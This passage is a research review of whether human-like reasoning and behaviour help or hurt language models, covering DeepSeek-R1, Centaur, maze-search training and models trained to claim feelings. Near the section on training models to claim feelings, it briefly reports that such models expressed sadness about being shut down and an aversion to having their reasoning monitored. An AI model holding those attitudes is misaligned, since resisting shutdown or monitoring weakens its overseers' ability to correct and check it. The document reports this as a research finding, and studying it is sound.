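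Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B closed only part of this gap. It generally showed the habits more often than the small Llama did, but it still seldom backtracked.

To test whether the habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues first trained the models briefly on solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed those habits. After this training and the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama did as well as Qwen.

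The team also primed copies of the models with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text as long as the real examples, to test whether the gain came from the extra computation that longer answers allow rather than from the habits. These copies of Llama ended at 30–35%, about the same as Llama without priming. Qwen stopped using the habits after training on empty reasoning.

Priming a model with examples that had wrong solutions worked as well as priming it with correct ones, provided the examples showed habits such as checking and backtracking. This may be because the examples get the model to use these habits, and the rewards in later reinforcement learning teach it which attempts succeed.

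Priming on Countdown solutions might have taught Llama about Countdown rather than a general habit, so the team also changed Llama's general training text. Checking and backtracking were uncommon in a sample of 200,000 mathematical documents from the web. The team picked out documents that contained the four habits and had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning. After training on 8.3 million tokens of this text, Llama improved about as much as Qwen did. An equal amount of mathematical text without the habits helped little.

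This is good evidence that the habits matter for small models learning Countdown, but weaker evidence about human likeness, because nobody compared the models' solutions with those of people playing the game. The team used GPT-4o-mini to identify the habits in the models' text, and called them human-like because they match descriptions of how experts solve problems.

### Which habits survived training

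When the team primed Llama with all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards. Each of the weakened habits persisted in models that had learned only that habit and backtracking.

This is surprising, because the solution to the puzzle above relies mostly on working backwards. Perhaps a model needs less planning than a person because it can write out many attempts with little effort. That would fit the view that people plan partly to save mental effort, but Gandhi and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

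Qwen also stopped putting its checks into words. Early in training it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures, though it must still have told right totals from wrong ones somehow. Its written reasoning became less like a person thinking aloud, while its accuracy stayed high.

### Reward without human examples

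The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to leave out human examples of reasoning altogether. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Developers usually train on example answers first. DeepSeek skipped that stage because human-written reasoning is hard to collect in large amounts and brings in cognitive biases, and because copying human thought could limit a model to the level of its examples and keep it from finding better, non-human methods. (A model can outperform the people it imitates, but copying them exactly does impose a limit.)

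A contrasting reason, given in an appendix, is that people often leave reflection and checking out of the solutions they write down. A textbook proof, for example, doesn't show the author's failed attempts, so a model trained on finished solutions may learn more about how people present their results than about how they think.

For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. A program scored them for correctness and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. Training then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

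advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose all 16 answers follow the format and four are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more probable, including all the steps in them, and the wrong ones less probable. Strange steps that lead to the right answer get the same reward as conventional ones. If all 16 answers are wrong, their rewards are identical and the model can't learn from comparing them, which helps explain why its starting habits matter so much.

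On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human competitor's score. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent in its reasoning, though nobody had rewarded the model for writing them. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and surged after step 8,000.

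But R1-Zero had already learned from human text. Its base model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, with a substantial share of mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledges that this exposed the model to many examples of reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. By DeepSeek's account, the base model could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning identified and strengthened the good ones. R1-Zero therefore shows that a model can learn to reason well without human demonstrations in post-training, but not that it would have discovered checking and backtracking if it had never read anything by people who do both.

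### The cost of readable reasoning

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek wanted users to be able to follow the reasoning of its public model, DeepSeek-R1. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. Another model used these rewrites as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained the base model on thousands of such examples and then put it through several more rounds of training.

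DeepSeek gave R1 a first-person reasoning style mainly to please users, who tend to find it more engaging. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that it reflects the company's design choices rather than human-like intelligence.

The table gives scores for R1-Zero, for the early version of R1 trained only on the rewritten examples, and for the finished R1.

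| Test | R1-Zero | Early R1 | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese school mathematics olympiad, 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |

In the first two columns, the early R1 does worse at mathematics than R1-Zero, but its human style may not be the reason, because R1-Zero had been through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning and the early R1 had not yet had any. DeepSeek attributes the weaker results to the small number of rewritten examples. Comparing R1-Zero with the finished R1 doesn't isolate the effect of style either, since the finished R1 also learned from about 800,000 further examples. R1-Zero still beat it on the olympiad and the science questions,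 which shows that unpolished reasoning can be very effective.

DeepSeek ran a better-controlled test of one part of readability, which was whether the reasoning stays in one language. It trained a seven-billion-parameter model with and without a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more. With it, the model kept to one language, did about as well in mathematics and did slightly worse in coding. This small drop in coding performance isn't purely an effect of making the reasoning more human-like, because bilingual people often mix their languages.

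### Steps from the wrong maze

A model's written steps may not be the reasoning that produces its answer, even when they include words like "wait". *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the content of the steps matters by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid.

Their training examples contained the record of a standard search program called A*. At each point, A* explores the cell with the lowest value of

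f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start to the cell and h is the distance from the cell to the goal, ignoring walls. If a cell is six moves from the start, and the goal is five columns and two rows away, then f is 6 + 7 = 13. The record lists every cell that the program considers, with its g and h. Because the rules are exact, a checking program can establish whether each step that a model writes is valid, which is very hard to do for ordinary prose.

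The team trained some models on mazes with the correct search records and others on the same mazes with the records shuffled, so that each maze came with another maze's record. The final paths were correct in both training sets. The table shows the share of new mazes that the models solved.

| Training mazes | Steps in the training data | Mazes of the same kind | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
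|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | From another maze | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 19.9% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | From another maze | 89.1% | 29.0% | 95.4% |

Maze-solving models trained on the wrong records did about as well as those trained on the correct ones, and sometimes much better, even though none of the steps they wrote were valid for the maze they were solving. Reinforcement learning then raised the accuracy of all four models that had learned to write steps. The model trained on correct records for mazes with random walls went from solving 56.2% of mazes to solving 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions that had valid steps fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

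It isn't clear why irrelevant steps help. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the extra text may act like a useful addition to the prompt, which doesn't have to make sense to a person. Consistency also seems to matter. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell as the team shuffled a larger share of the records, then recovered when almost all were shuffled.

These results count against the idea that a model benefits from writing steps only if the steps are correct. They are weaker evidence about human-like steps, because both sets of records were equally unlike human thought. An A* record is a long list of coordinates and costs that no person would produce while solving a maze. The results are also consistent with Gandhi and colleagues' finding that placeholder text was useless, since the shuffled records were still varied and well formed. Gandhi and colleagues' wrong solutions were at least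 attempts at the right puzzle, so they could still teach a model to check the numbers it was given.

The result is weaker for a model that has already learned from human text. The team trained Qwen3-8B in the same ways, with the A* records written as English sentences. Correct steps clearly helped on mazes with long corridors, where the model solved 99.3% with them, 76.6% with steps from another maze and 78.2% with no steps. On cave-like mazes the figures were 53.4%, 38.1% and 61.5%. Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with their others, but steps from another maze did no better than no steps on four of the five kinds of maze. Qwen3-8B may have seen mazes in pretraining, which would explain why it did so well without steps.

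*Position* (2025), a paper from the same research group, argues that people should stop describing this intermediate text as reasoning or thinking. *Beyond Semantics* makes the more cautious claim that the text can have a meaning people understand but doesn't need one, and the maze experiments support only this claim.

### Do written checks catch errors?

Larger models' written checks do seem to catch errors. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,260 pieces of reasoning by five models, including DeepSeek-R1, on competition mathematics, science questions and debates in *ReasoningFlow*. They split the text into almost 248,000 steps and used Google's Gemini models to label what each step did and which earlier steps it relied on.

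Earlier research found that when a model reviews a finished solution, it usually repeats its answer, right or wrong. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning models check their work along the way more often than they check a final answer, about 19 times per piece compared with six. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the original was right 64% of the time and the replacement 84%. The final answer was also more likely to rest on the replacement than on the original.

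The models' comments on their own work also gave some indication of whether a step was correct. Models were right in 78.1% of the steps they commented on favourably, 66.2% of those they were unsure about and 45.6% of those they criticised. A reader could use these comments to decide what to check, although more than a fifth of the favourably rated steps were wrong.

Only 14.4% of the wrong steps in the reasoning led to a wrong answer. Nearly 80% played no part in the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach, and another 6% contributed to an answer that was still correct. An error partway through a model's reasoning therefore doesn't mean that its answer is wrong.

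However, the way the steps connect in the text doesn't reveal how the model computes. Lee and colleagues hid one step from the network and measured how much the probabilities of a later step changed. They compared these effects with the links a reader would see in the text, such as those between a conclusion and its premises. The measured effects predicted those links barely better than assuming that each step depends on the ones just before it. The checks may improve the answers without working inside the model as they would in a person's argument.

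### Reasoning length and difficulty

People usually take longer over harder problems, and developers often describe a model's long reasoning as thinking harder. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this description by comparing the length of a model's reasoning with the number of steps the A* search algorithm needed for the same maze.

The model trained on mazes without loops wrote more for harder mazes when they were like those in its training data. The rank correlation between the length of its steps and the length of A*'s was 0.98 on these mazes, but only 0.02 on mazes with random walls. The team also gave it 100 grids with a clear path from start to goal, which a person would solve at a glance. It solved five, and in many cases wrote until it reached its length limit. The length of its steps seemed to depend more on how unfamiliar a maze was than on how hard it was.

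The number of steps A* needs is only one measure of difficulty and may not match how long people would take. The experiment also used small models trained only on mazes. DeepSeek reports that R1 writes less for simple tasks and more for complex ones, although it still writes too much for some easy questions. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes writing too much on easy questions as a common problem. On trivial questions, reasoning models can write tens or hundreds of times as much as other models for almost no gain. According to the survey, accuracy often rises with reasoning length up to a point and then falls.

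### Weighing evidence

Reasoning can also bring a model's decisions closer to people's. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models in a game with four buttons. One button lights up red 90% of the time and the other three 50% of the time; otherwise they light up green. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then guesses which one is most likely to light up red. Of the 50 human participants, 46 completed all 100 games.

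At the start, each button has a 25% chance of being the right one. If the player presses A and sees red, Bayes' rule raises A's probability to

0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 37.5%

A second red raises it to 52%, but a green on the third press lowers it to 18%, because green is five times as likely from an ordinary button. A good player has to remember all the results and weigh each one correctly.

Perfect play wins 67.8% of games. Guiomar and colleagues attribute part of each player's shortfall from that rate to pressing uninformative buttons and the rest to drawing the wrong conclusion from the results.

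| | Lost by choosing buttons poorly | Lost by judging results poorly |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

With these losses, people won about 61% of games and the models about 60%, though people were better at gathering evidence and the models were better at judging it. Models and people can reach similar accuracy through different processes, as they also do when adding two numbers.

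In the eight language models tested with both little and extended reasoning, extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor judgement by 10.9 points and the loss from poor choices by only 3.0. The researchers also fitted a model of behaviour to each player, with a parameter, β, that describes memory. When β is positive, a result from k rounds ago has a weight of e^(−βk), so at β = 0.5 a result from three rounds ago keeps only 22% of its weight. Extended reasoning generally moved β closer to zero, which means perfect memory, and made the final choices follow the evidence more closely. Both changes moved the language models towards the values that described people.

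Guiomar and colleagues call this a shift towards human-like strategies. But people are fairly good at this game, so becoming more human-like here mostly means becoming more accurate. The models improved by losing faults that people had to a lesser degree, such as sticking with an early favourite. Several models equalled or overtook people at judging the results. The experiment therefore doesn't show that resembling people helps a model beyond the benefit of weighing evidence correctly. Versions of Centaur, the model trained to predict human choices, did little better than chance.

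The researchers found signs of the same change inside one model, gpt-oss-20b. In one game, the evidence first favoured button C and then, from about round 11, button A. With extended reasoning, the model's internal activity moved from a pattern associated with choosing C to one associated with choosing A, but with little reasoning it stayed close to the pattern for C. This is a correlation in a single example, but it suggests that the additional reasoning affected how the model tracked the evidence, not only how it wrote about it.

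### Tasks where deliberation hurts people

If written reasoning works somewhat like human deliberation, it might also fail where deliberation fails. For example, witnesses who describe a face in words can become worse at recognising it. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this idea in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*. They gave models, with and without chain of thought, six kinds of task on which psychologists had found that thinking in words makes people do worse.

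| Task | Effect of reasoning on models | Example (without → with reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising strings that follow hidden letter rules | Worse in seven of eight models | GPT-4o: 87.5% → 64.4% |
| Picking out a face seen earlier | Worse in all six models | GPT-4o: 64.0% → 51.2% |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | Slower in all three models | GPT-4o: 2.9 → 12.5 rounds |
| Spotting a logical inconsistency | Mixed | GPT-4o: 53.2% → 93.9% |
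| Judging when water in a tilted glass reaches the rim | No clear effect | GPT-4o: 38% → 40% |
| Choosing the best of four apartments | Mostly better | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 81% → 95% |

The third task is the clearest case of reasoning doing harm. The model had to learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belonged to, going through the list repeatedly with feedback. One feature predicted the group for eight of the ten vehicles, while the licence plates identified every vehicle exactly. Without reasoning, GPT-4o usually got the whole list right by the second or third round. With reasoning, it still got only about eight right after 15 rounds, the same score it would get by following the general rule. People who have to explain each answer make the same mistake, because explaining leads them to look for a simple rule.

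Here a human-like way of thinking made models less accurate, but when Liu and colleagues' prompt firmly told them to match the licence plates, reasoning was as accurate as answering directly. The models could reason their way to the right method but tended not to choose it on their own.

Where reasoning didn't hurt, models often lacked the limitation that causes people's errors. In the original apartment experiment, people saw 48 facts for four seconds each and couldn't hold them all in mind. A model has all the facts in its prompt and can add up the good and bad points. (Llama 3.1 70B did much worse with reasoning, but mainly because it often failed to give an answer.) In the logic task, the original participants had no training in logic, while models have read a great deal about it. Even so, Claude 3 Opus was less accurate with reasoning on all three sets of questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro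 on two. Liu and colleagues caution that they had to change the tasks to suit the models, which could also explain why the effect seen in people disappeared.

The researchers used 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without reasoning to check whether psychology had helped them find tasks where reasoning hurts performance. In 100,000 random draws of 50 comparisons, the average drop in performance was never larger than in their own 50 results. This test overstates the certainty, since those 50 results came from only six tasks and many of them repeat the same task with another model. In the study's most striking result, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on a sample of the letter-rule problems where GPT-4o scored 94.0% without reasoning. The two are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

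All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and o1-preview was the only one trained to reason at length. Later studies have found similar patterns on other tasks, which makes the general idea more credible but doesn't replicate the six results. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped with questions about what people mean in social situations, but it could hurt on everyday physics and on questions that depend on how far a word such as "all" applies. On those questions, the model sometimes reached the right answer first and then changed it to a wrong one as it kept reasoning.

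*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe or intend. Longer reasoning was associated with wrong answers, and models did best with a moderate amount. The length itself probably caused some of the harm, since limiting it reduced the problem, though hard questions could also lead to both long reasoning and mistakes. Other errors occurred because the models often started from the multiple-choice options and looked for reasons to support one of them. They did better when they had to work out an answer before comparing it with the options.

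## What happens when models are trained or prompted to act like people

Developers built most of the models discussed so far to give useful answers, and any resemblance to people was a by-product. A more direct test for a tradeoff is to make a model more human-like on purpose and see how its other abilities change. Researchers have done this by training models on records of human choices, training them to talk more like people, and prompting them to act as a person.

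Where researchers measured other abilities, the losses were mostly small. But the results depend on which kind of human likeness the researchers aimed for, and no method produced a model that behaves like a person in every respect.

### How Centaur learned from experiments

Centaur was built to match human behaviour in the broad sense. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes how the base model Llama 3.1 70B was trained further on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. In one transcript, a participant repeatedly picks one of four options, and the text gives the points earned after each pick.

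The team computed the ordinary next-word loss only on the participants' responses, so the model was trained to predict what people chose rather than the instructions or the points.

The team also left Llama's own weights unchanged. They used a method called low-rank adaptation, which adds a small trainable part to each layer. If X is the input to a layer and W its original weights, the new output is

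Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

where L₁ and L₂ are two thin matrices that training adjusts, and α controls how much they matter. A matrix W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns contains about 67 million numbers. With the width of 8 that the team used, L₁ and L₂ together contain only 131,072. Over the whole network, the added numbers came to 0.15% of Llama's parameters. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor.

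The team trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%, then on experiments that weren't in the training data. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of people's responses, and lower values mean better predictions. The specialised models are mathematical models psychologists designed for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
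| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject left out of training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a person's actual response a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama.

The team also had Centaur play some of the games by itself to see how it behaved over a whole session. In a game where players choose between two options with unknown payoffs, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. Unlike many language models, it also explored the less familiar option about as much as people did.

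Centaur shares a weakness with people. In a study of simple economic games, participants had to predict the moves either of other people or of an artificial player. Centaur predicted people correctly 64% of the time and the artificial player 35% of the time, and human participants showed the same pattern. Binz and colleagues count this match as a success, but it would be a drawback for someone who wanted to predict the artificial player. Without a score for Llama on the same task, it isn't clear that the training caused the weakness.

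### Centaur's scores on ordinary tests

Learning from human choices does not seem to have taught Centaur to make human errors everywhere. Binz and colleagues report that it performed as well as Llama on standard benchmarks, and better on some. An earlier version of the paper, *Centaur*, reports that the model matched Llama on metabench, a condensed set of well-known tests of knowledge and reasoning, and did significantly better on TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions. It also outperformed Llama in every experiment in CogBench, a set of seven psychology experiments adapted for language models, while its behaviour moved closer to people's on all ten measures used.

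Centaur's stable benchmark scores are the best available evidence that a model can become more human-like without losing general ability. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the benchmark questions are very different from the training data. Psych-101 consists mainly of learning and decision tasks, so it gave Centaur little opportunity to pick up misconceptions about history or health. The model may have learned to choose as people do in transcripts of experiments but still answer other questions as it did before, which would explain the stable scores.

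The comparison is also with a base model, whereas most users would otherwise use the instruction-tuned version of Llama. A model can perform as well as its base version and still be a much worse assistant than the instruction-tuned version.

A simpler explanation for the CogBench result is that when a model scores below people, becoming more like them raises its score, as it did in the four-button game.

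### Centaur on new tasks

Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted people better by an average effect size of 0.28 on Psych-201 tasks that were not in its training data. The standard error was 0.10, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. Ordinary instruction tuning made predictions worse by 0.11.

These tasks still involve predicting one person's next response in a session, which Centaur was trained to do. It was not trained to estimate figures for groups, such as the percentage of a country's people who trust their government, so the gain may not carry over to those forecasts.

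The content of the training mattered in Binz and colleagues' original tests, which compared Centaur with three other versions of Llama trained to follow instructions, reason or play roles. None of the three predicted the responses in Psych-101 better than the base model did.

### Does Centaur understand the tasks?

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that Centaur exploits superficial patterns in people's responses and doesn't understand its instructions. They took the four tasks on which it had predicted people best and changed its input in three ways:

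- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each round.
- They removed everything except the participant's choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever else the text said.

A model that obeyed the last instruction would always predict J, and so would predict people badly. (Some press reports describe the instruction as "choose option A".) Centaur still predicted people well. With the instructions missing or misleading, it beat the specialised models on all four tasks and the original Llama on two. Given only the choices, it beat the specialised models on two. It did best with the full, original input, so it made some use of the instructions and descriptions.

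Although the misleading order is a good test of an assistant, it is a doubtful test of a model meant to predict people, because the text after the order shows a participant who sometimes presses J and sometimes presses other keys. Anyone predicting that participant's next response would conclude that the participant was ignoring the order, and so would ignore it when making the prediction.

A participant's earlier choices also carry information about them. For example, if a participant choosing between two keys repeated their previous choice in 80% of rounds, a model that predicted from this habit alone, with no information about the task, would have a negative log-likelihood of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Centaur's advantage seems to depend heavily on such habits. In two experiments, its developers had it predict each response without the earlier ones, and it did only about as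 well as the specialised models. Those models were at a disadvantage in the main comparison because the team had fitted each with one set of parameters for all participants, which limited how far they could adapt to an individual.

These objections don't refute Liu and Ding's main point that good predictions don't show that Centaur makes choices as a person would, by reading the instructions and trying to do the task. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the related argument that interpreting a fine-tuned model's results requires carefully examining its training data.

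Centaur's developers had not responded when Live Science asked them about the criticism for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told the site that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof but had not refuted the broader programme, since they tested only four tasks. The gain on unseen tasks in Psych-201 counts against the idea that Centaur merely memorised its training data, but it doesn't show that Centaur understands instructions, because habits such as repeating the last choice could carry over between tasks.

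Other critics, like Bowers and his colleagues, object that Centaur lacks human limits. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that it can recall more digits than people can. Training did teach it something about how people remember digits, since its negative log-likelihood on that task was 0.55, compared with Llama's 0.66. But learning which mistakes people make does not take away Centaur's ability to look back at the whole list at every step.

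There is some evidence that the model changes internally. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of 94 people playing a decision game better than Llama's did. The best predictions were for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand that participants used to respond. Centaur's activity may therefore match the brain mainly because both contain information about the coming choice. For brain scans of people reading sentences, the improvement over Llama was barely significant.

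### Training models to claim feelings

Some training makes a model more human-like in how it talks rather than in what it chooses. Developers usually train assistants not to claim feelings or desires, but in *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) rewarded five small models for claiming them. The researchers do not claim that the models feel anything.

The researchers wrote 100 questions, such as "Do you fear death?", and used 90 of them for training. The model wrote several answers to each question, and a copy of the original model scored each answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it suggested feelings, will or awareness. Training then made the high-scoring answers more probable. Afterwards, one model described "a sense of anxiety" about its existence coming to an end. The trained models still said they were AI when asked whether they were human.

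Extra training of any kind tends to lower a small model's scores. To separate this from the effect of human-like answers, the team trained a second copy of each model with the reward reversed, which made it colder and more machine-like. The table gives the human-like copy's score minus the machine-like copy's, in percentage points, averaged over five training runs.

| Test | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
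|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −1.66 | −0.11 | −0.22 | +0.18 | −0.26 |
| Reading, with some unanswerable questions | −1.54 | −0.14 | 0.00 | −0.29 | −0.14 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | −1.89 | −0.54 | −0.56 | −1.40 | −0.87 |
| Social questions that the text leaves open | −1.62 | −0.82 | −0.38 | −3.58 | −0.87 |
| Social questions that the text answers | +1.52 | +0.02 | +0.16 | +0.44 | +0.48 |
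| Correct answers, mostly after a user's opinion | +0.78 | +0.21 | +0.45 | +0.28 | +1.57 |

The smallest model got worse at following instructions and at reading, while the larger ones hardly changed. Truthfulness fell in all five models, as did accuracy on questions that invite a stereotype when the text gives no basis for an answer and the model should say so. When the text did answer the question, the human-like copies were slightly more accurate. They were also right more often in a test of whether users' opinions sway a model.

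The human-like copies' greater willingness to commit to an answer could explain most of this pattern. In the test with user opinions, the human-like copies of all five models gave an explicit answer more often. Committing helps when a model knows the answer but hurts when it should admit that it doesn't. The reward may have encouraged this willingness, since the judge was told to ignore logical consistency when scoring. Ishikawa and colleagues suggest instead that the models became somewhat scatterbrained, as people are, but they didn't test either explanation.

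The design can't show whether the training made the models less truthful than the originals. If the human-like copy scores one point below the machine-like copy, it may have lost a point or the machine-like copy may have gained one. The team also generally chose versions of the human-like copies that had moved further from the original model than the machine-like copies had, which could account for some of the gap. That doesn't explain the results for the smallest model, which had the largest gap in truthfulness even though its human-like copy had moved less than its machine-like copy.

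Benchmarks may also miss side effects. Ishikawa and colleagues cite work by Chua and colleagues, who trained models to claim consciousness. Those models remained helpful on practical tasks, but they expressed sadness about being shut down and an aversion to having their reasoning monitored, although neither appeared in the training text.

### Training models to chat like people

Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, trained models to pass more easily for a person in conversation, and report no loss of overall performance. They began with transcripts of a Turing test, a modern version of Turing's imitation game. GPT-5 listed what seemed to distinguish the people from the machines, and the team reduced its reasons to 16 traits. A conversation's score is

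score = Σ (agreement with trait × weight of trait) + constant

where GPT-5 rates the agreement from 1 to 5. The team chose the weights that best separated people from machines in the transcripts. Brief, casual replies had the largest weight, 1.37, followed by small typos and informal grammar, at 0.71. Several traits that sound human had negative weights, including playful humour and idiomatic phrasing.

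Much of the human likeness measured by this formula is superficial. In a separate set of conversations about cancer care, those between two people scored 3.0 points higher on average than those between a person and an AI. A model could close most of that gap just by keeping its replies brief and casual, because raising the rating for this from 2 to 4 adds 2.7 points.

The team had existing models play patients with invented life stories, scored the conversations, and formed 7,175 pairs in which one conversation scored clearly higher. They then trained seven models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, to prefer the higher-scoring conversation in each pair.

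In a test with 69 people who played doctors, the trained version of Qwen2.5-14B was judged more human in 62% of its comparisons, compared with 54% for the version without this training and 34% for GPT-4o-mini. To explain their choices, participants often mentioned natural conversation, short replies, and signs of AI such as long dashes. These are mostly features of style, and a model can write in a human style without making human errors of judgment.

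The two studies of human manner seem to disagree about the cost, but they measured different things.

| | Ishikawa and colleagues | Hasan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rewarded | Expressing feelings, will and awareness | Chatting briefly and casually |
| Training data | 90 questions about the model itself | 7,175 pairs of medical conversations |
| Model sizes | 0.6 to 8 billion parameters | 1 to 72 billion parameters |
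| Comparison | Copies trained in the opposite direction | The same models before training |
| Tests of other abilities | Instructions, reasoning, reading, truthfulness, bias and others | Emotional intelligence |

Hasan and colleagues base their claim about overall performance on two tests of emotional intelligence and acknowledge that they didn't test other abilities widely. On one of those tests, the three smallest models improved by 4 to 13 points and the four largest got worse by 0.3 to 2.4 points. Ishikawa and colleagues also found no consistent effect on emotional intelligence, so the two studies' results agree on the one ability that both measured. HAL may also have made models less truthful, but no one tested for this.

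Model size probably explains part of the difference, since the clearest losses in the first study were in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, smaller than any in the second. Size can't explain the truthfulness result, because some of the models that lost truthfulness were as large as HAL's smaller models.

In different studies, truthfulness also rose after training on human choices and fell, at least relative to a machine-like copy of the model, after training to express feelings. The effect of "human-like" training on truthfulness therefore seems to depend on which human behaviour the training rewards and whether that behaviour conflicts with being right.

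### Describing the person in the prompt

Prompting is the easiest way to ask a model for human behaviour, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Many researchers use persona prompts, in which they describe a person and ask the model to answer as that person would. Binz and colleagues used Psych-201 to test whether persona prompts help to predict individuals' behaviour. Before each transcript, they added an imaginary interview that gave the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available.

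The effect on predictions was close to zero, ranging from −0.02 (slightly worse) to 0.02 (slightly better), for both base and instruction-tuned models. It was also close to zero in studies of how behaviour changes as children grow up, where age should be informative.

One possible reason is that the models could already see each participant's earlier responses. If someone has taken nine of the last ten gambles, knowing that they are 35 adds little. A persona might help more at the start of a session, when the model has no responses to go on. Binz and colleagues also note that earlier studies found persona prompts useful for predicting populations, where the aim is to get the overall share of each response right.

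More detailed descriptions may work better. *The AI interviewer* describes how Park and colleagues built over 1,000 simulated people from interviews with real ones. The simulations matched the participants' answers to a social survey nearly as reliably as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. This is a demanding comparison, because people don't always give the same answer twice. But the survey covered stated opinions and personal facts, and an interview can reveal a person's political views far more directly than which of two keys they will press in round 40 of a memory game.

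In SimBench, Hu and colleagues found that models prompted with a description of a group had the most trouble when the group was defined by religion or ideology.

### Passing for a person

A prompt is much better at changing how human a model sounds. Hasan and colleagues cite a 2025 Turing test by Jones and Bergen in which judges compared a model with a real person and had to choose which one was human. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B about half the time, and smaller systems far less often.

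The models were prompted to play a human character. An assistant that normally presents itself as an AI can follow such a prompt without retraining, and the same weights can still produce ordinary assistant answers in the next conversation. In this respect, a model can be both human-like and useful, as long as users request the two behaviors separately.

The Turing test measures style over a short conversation. Judges didn't check whether the model neglects base rates or changes its answer when a question describes gains as losses. Turing expected that a machine would have to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to pass. But in Hasan and colleagues' analysis of the 2025 transcripts, the best clues were length and polish, and a model can remove those clues without getting any answers wrong.

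### Simulated students and patients

A teacher who tries out a lesson on a simulated student needs the model to learn at a realistic speed and get stuck where students do, as well as sound like a student. This requires a capable model to leave some of its abilities unused.

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. In each practice round, players chose any of six potions and tried to find its recipe by putting ingredients in the right order. A simple potion used two of the four available ingredients, which gave 12 possible recipes, and a difficult one used all four, which gave 24. After practising, players faced a surprise test on all six potions.

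People found the right recipe in 40% of their attempts during practice and 64% on the surprise test, with large differences between individuals. Many tried the possible recipes in order and then rehearsed the ones they had found. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during practice but worse on the test, because they tended to find one recipe and keep repeating it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost perfectly on the test. None of the models reproduced the variety among people, and none tried recipes in the orderly way people did.

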